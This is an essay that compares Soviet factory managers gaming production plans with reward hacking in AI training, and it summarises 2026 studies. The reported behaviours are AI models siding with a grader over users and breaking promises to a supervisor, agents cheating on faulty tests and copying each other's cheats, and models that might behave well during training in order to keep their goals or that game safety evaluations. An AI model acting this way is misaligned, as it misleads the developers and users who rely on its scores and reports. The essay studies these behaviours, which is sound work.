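A Soviet director wanted the bonus, knew the rules and could look for a new trick when the planners blocked an old one. Training can produce gaming without anyone acting this way. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a training loop that runs many instances of a model, carries those whose actions earn reward into the next round and drops the rest. If an automated scorer checks only whether the task is complete, completing it earns the reward even in situations where a human judge would have objected.

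*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a trait can spread during training with little purpose on the model's part. In its experiment, a simple policy chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, and the reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. The actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward. This trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative.

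If all AI training worked like this, the comparison with managers would be misleading. Training would reinforce the high-scoring responses among those the policy happened to try. Closing a loophole would end the reinforcement for using it, and the policy would not deliberately search for another.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can produce a model that is more like a Soviet factory manager. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. High scores alone are not evidence of reward-seeking, because a model can reliably earn high rewards without representing the idea of reward.

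Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the work. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

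The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

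The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely to side with the grader over users or developers during training, although the trend varied between evaluations. Its preferences changed much less when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

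This is the best evidence that the comparison with managers could become more accurate. A model that pursues the grader's approval can satisfy a new criterion without changing what it pursues, much as a director could switch from meeting a target in tons to meeting one in rubles. If the model correctly guesses what the grader wants, it gets the same reward as a model that is trying to help the user, so there is no difference in reward for training to act on.

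The results come from versions of o3 that had no safety training, so they do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The test can also miss a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and submitted the code that the user preferred. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) described an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to tell why, but reinforcement learning on checkable tasks evidently does not turn every model into a reward-seeker.

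The variety of the training may be one reason for such differences. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If all of them use one environment, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to earn reward. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick has only 100 chances, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards still has 10,000. *Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

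*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a way to test such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The aim is to find out which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause.

If variety does encourage reward-seeking, developers could be making it worse when they respond to a narrow exploit by adding more kinds of tasks, as they often do. Soviet managers may have faced a similar incentive. Each new indicator made some trick less useful, but skill at bargaining with the ministry helped managers under all of them.

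A few models also reason about the effects of training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that this model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that taking an action now might make future models more likely to take it. Soviet managers also looked beyond the current reward when they held back output to avoid a harder plan. In the reported cases, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals, so this was not gaming. But a model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals.

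### One flaw, many copies

AI can also make gaming worse than it was in Soviet industry. A director tried a few ways of meeting the plan each year, while a training run may try millions of responses. Gaming can also set in suddenly, whereas Soviet planners usually had years of complaints to warn them. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then collapsed. They also cite one in which a simulated runner learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulation.

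Every user of a model also gets the same parameters, so an exploit learned in training reaches all of them at once, whereas each Soviet factory had to discover a trick or copy it. But repairs can reach every user at once too, because a developer can replace the faulty model everywhere, while Gosplan could not quickly retrain 40,000 directors.

Cheating can also spread between AI agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent received a problem from *ImpossibleBench* with one faulty test, so it could pass only by cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work.

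Vaid then varied how many accepted cheats each agent could see in a record of its teammates' submissions. These are the percentages of agents that cheated:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the rejected work still cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations, that an accepted cheat may serve as permission and that any working cheat, accepted or not, shows the next agent how to cheat.

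To test how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but it reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings were much less effective after a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when the same cheat had no label.

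Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Other Claude models or set-ups may give different results, since another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

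The experiments show that a developer who tests agents one at a time can badly underestimate how often they will cheat together. They don't test whether countermeasures used during training will fail, because the agents' parameters stayed fixed.

Starting again with a new agent also removed most of the habit, and this is much easier than replacing a factory's management. When the same conversation continued, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

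### Who wants to believe the numbers?

A Soviet ministry had reason to accept a doubtful report because its own plan was the sum of its factories' plans. AI developers have a similar reason to accept a doubtful score, since high scores help them release products and beat competitors. Hu and colleagues note that the documents published with recent leading models show these models engaging in reward hacking. The developers released them anyway, as the Soviet army accepted tanks with known defects. Releasing the models may have been reasonable, since a model that sometimes cheats can still be very useful, and publishing the fault gives customers a warning that Soviet buyers seldom received.

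Developers can be as tempted to trust good safety results as good test scores. A reward-seeking model may do well on a safety evaluation because it recognizes what the evaluators want, and a developer under pressure to release the model could accept the result in good faith.

Outsiders can correct for some of this distortion. The CIA estimated that Soviet growth averaged 3.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1987, well below the official figure. Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who distrusted the official statistics, arrived at the same average.

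Estimates of how much the country produced were much further apart. In Harrison's comparison, published figures for Soviet income per head in the late 1980s ranged from 12 to 57 per cent of the American level. Analysts outside the Soviet Union disagreed mostly because they deducted different amounts for poor quality, limited variety and shortages. Independent evaluators of AI could similarly agree that a model has improved more slowly than its test scores imply, but disagree about how good its work is.
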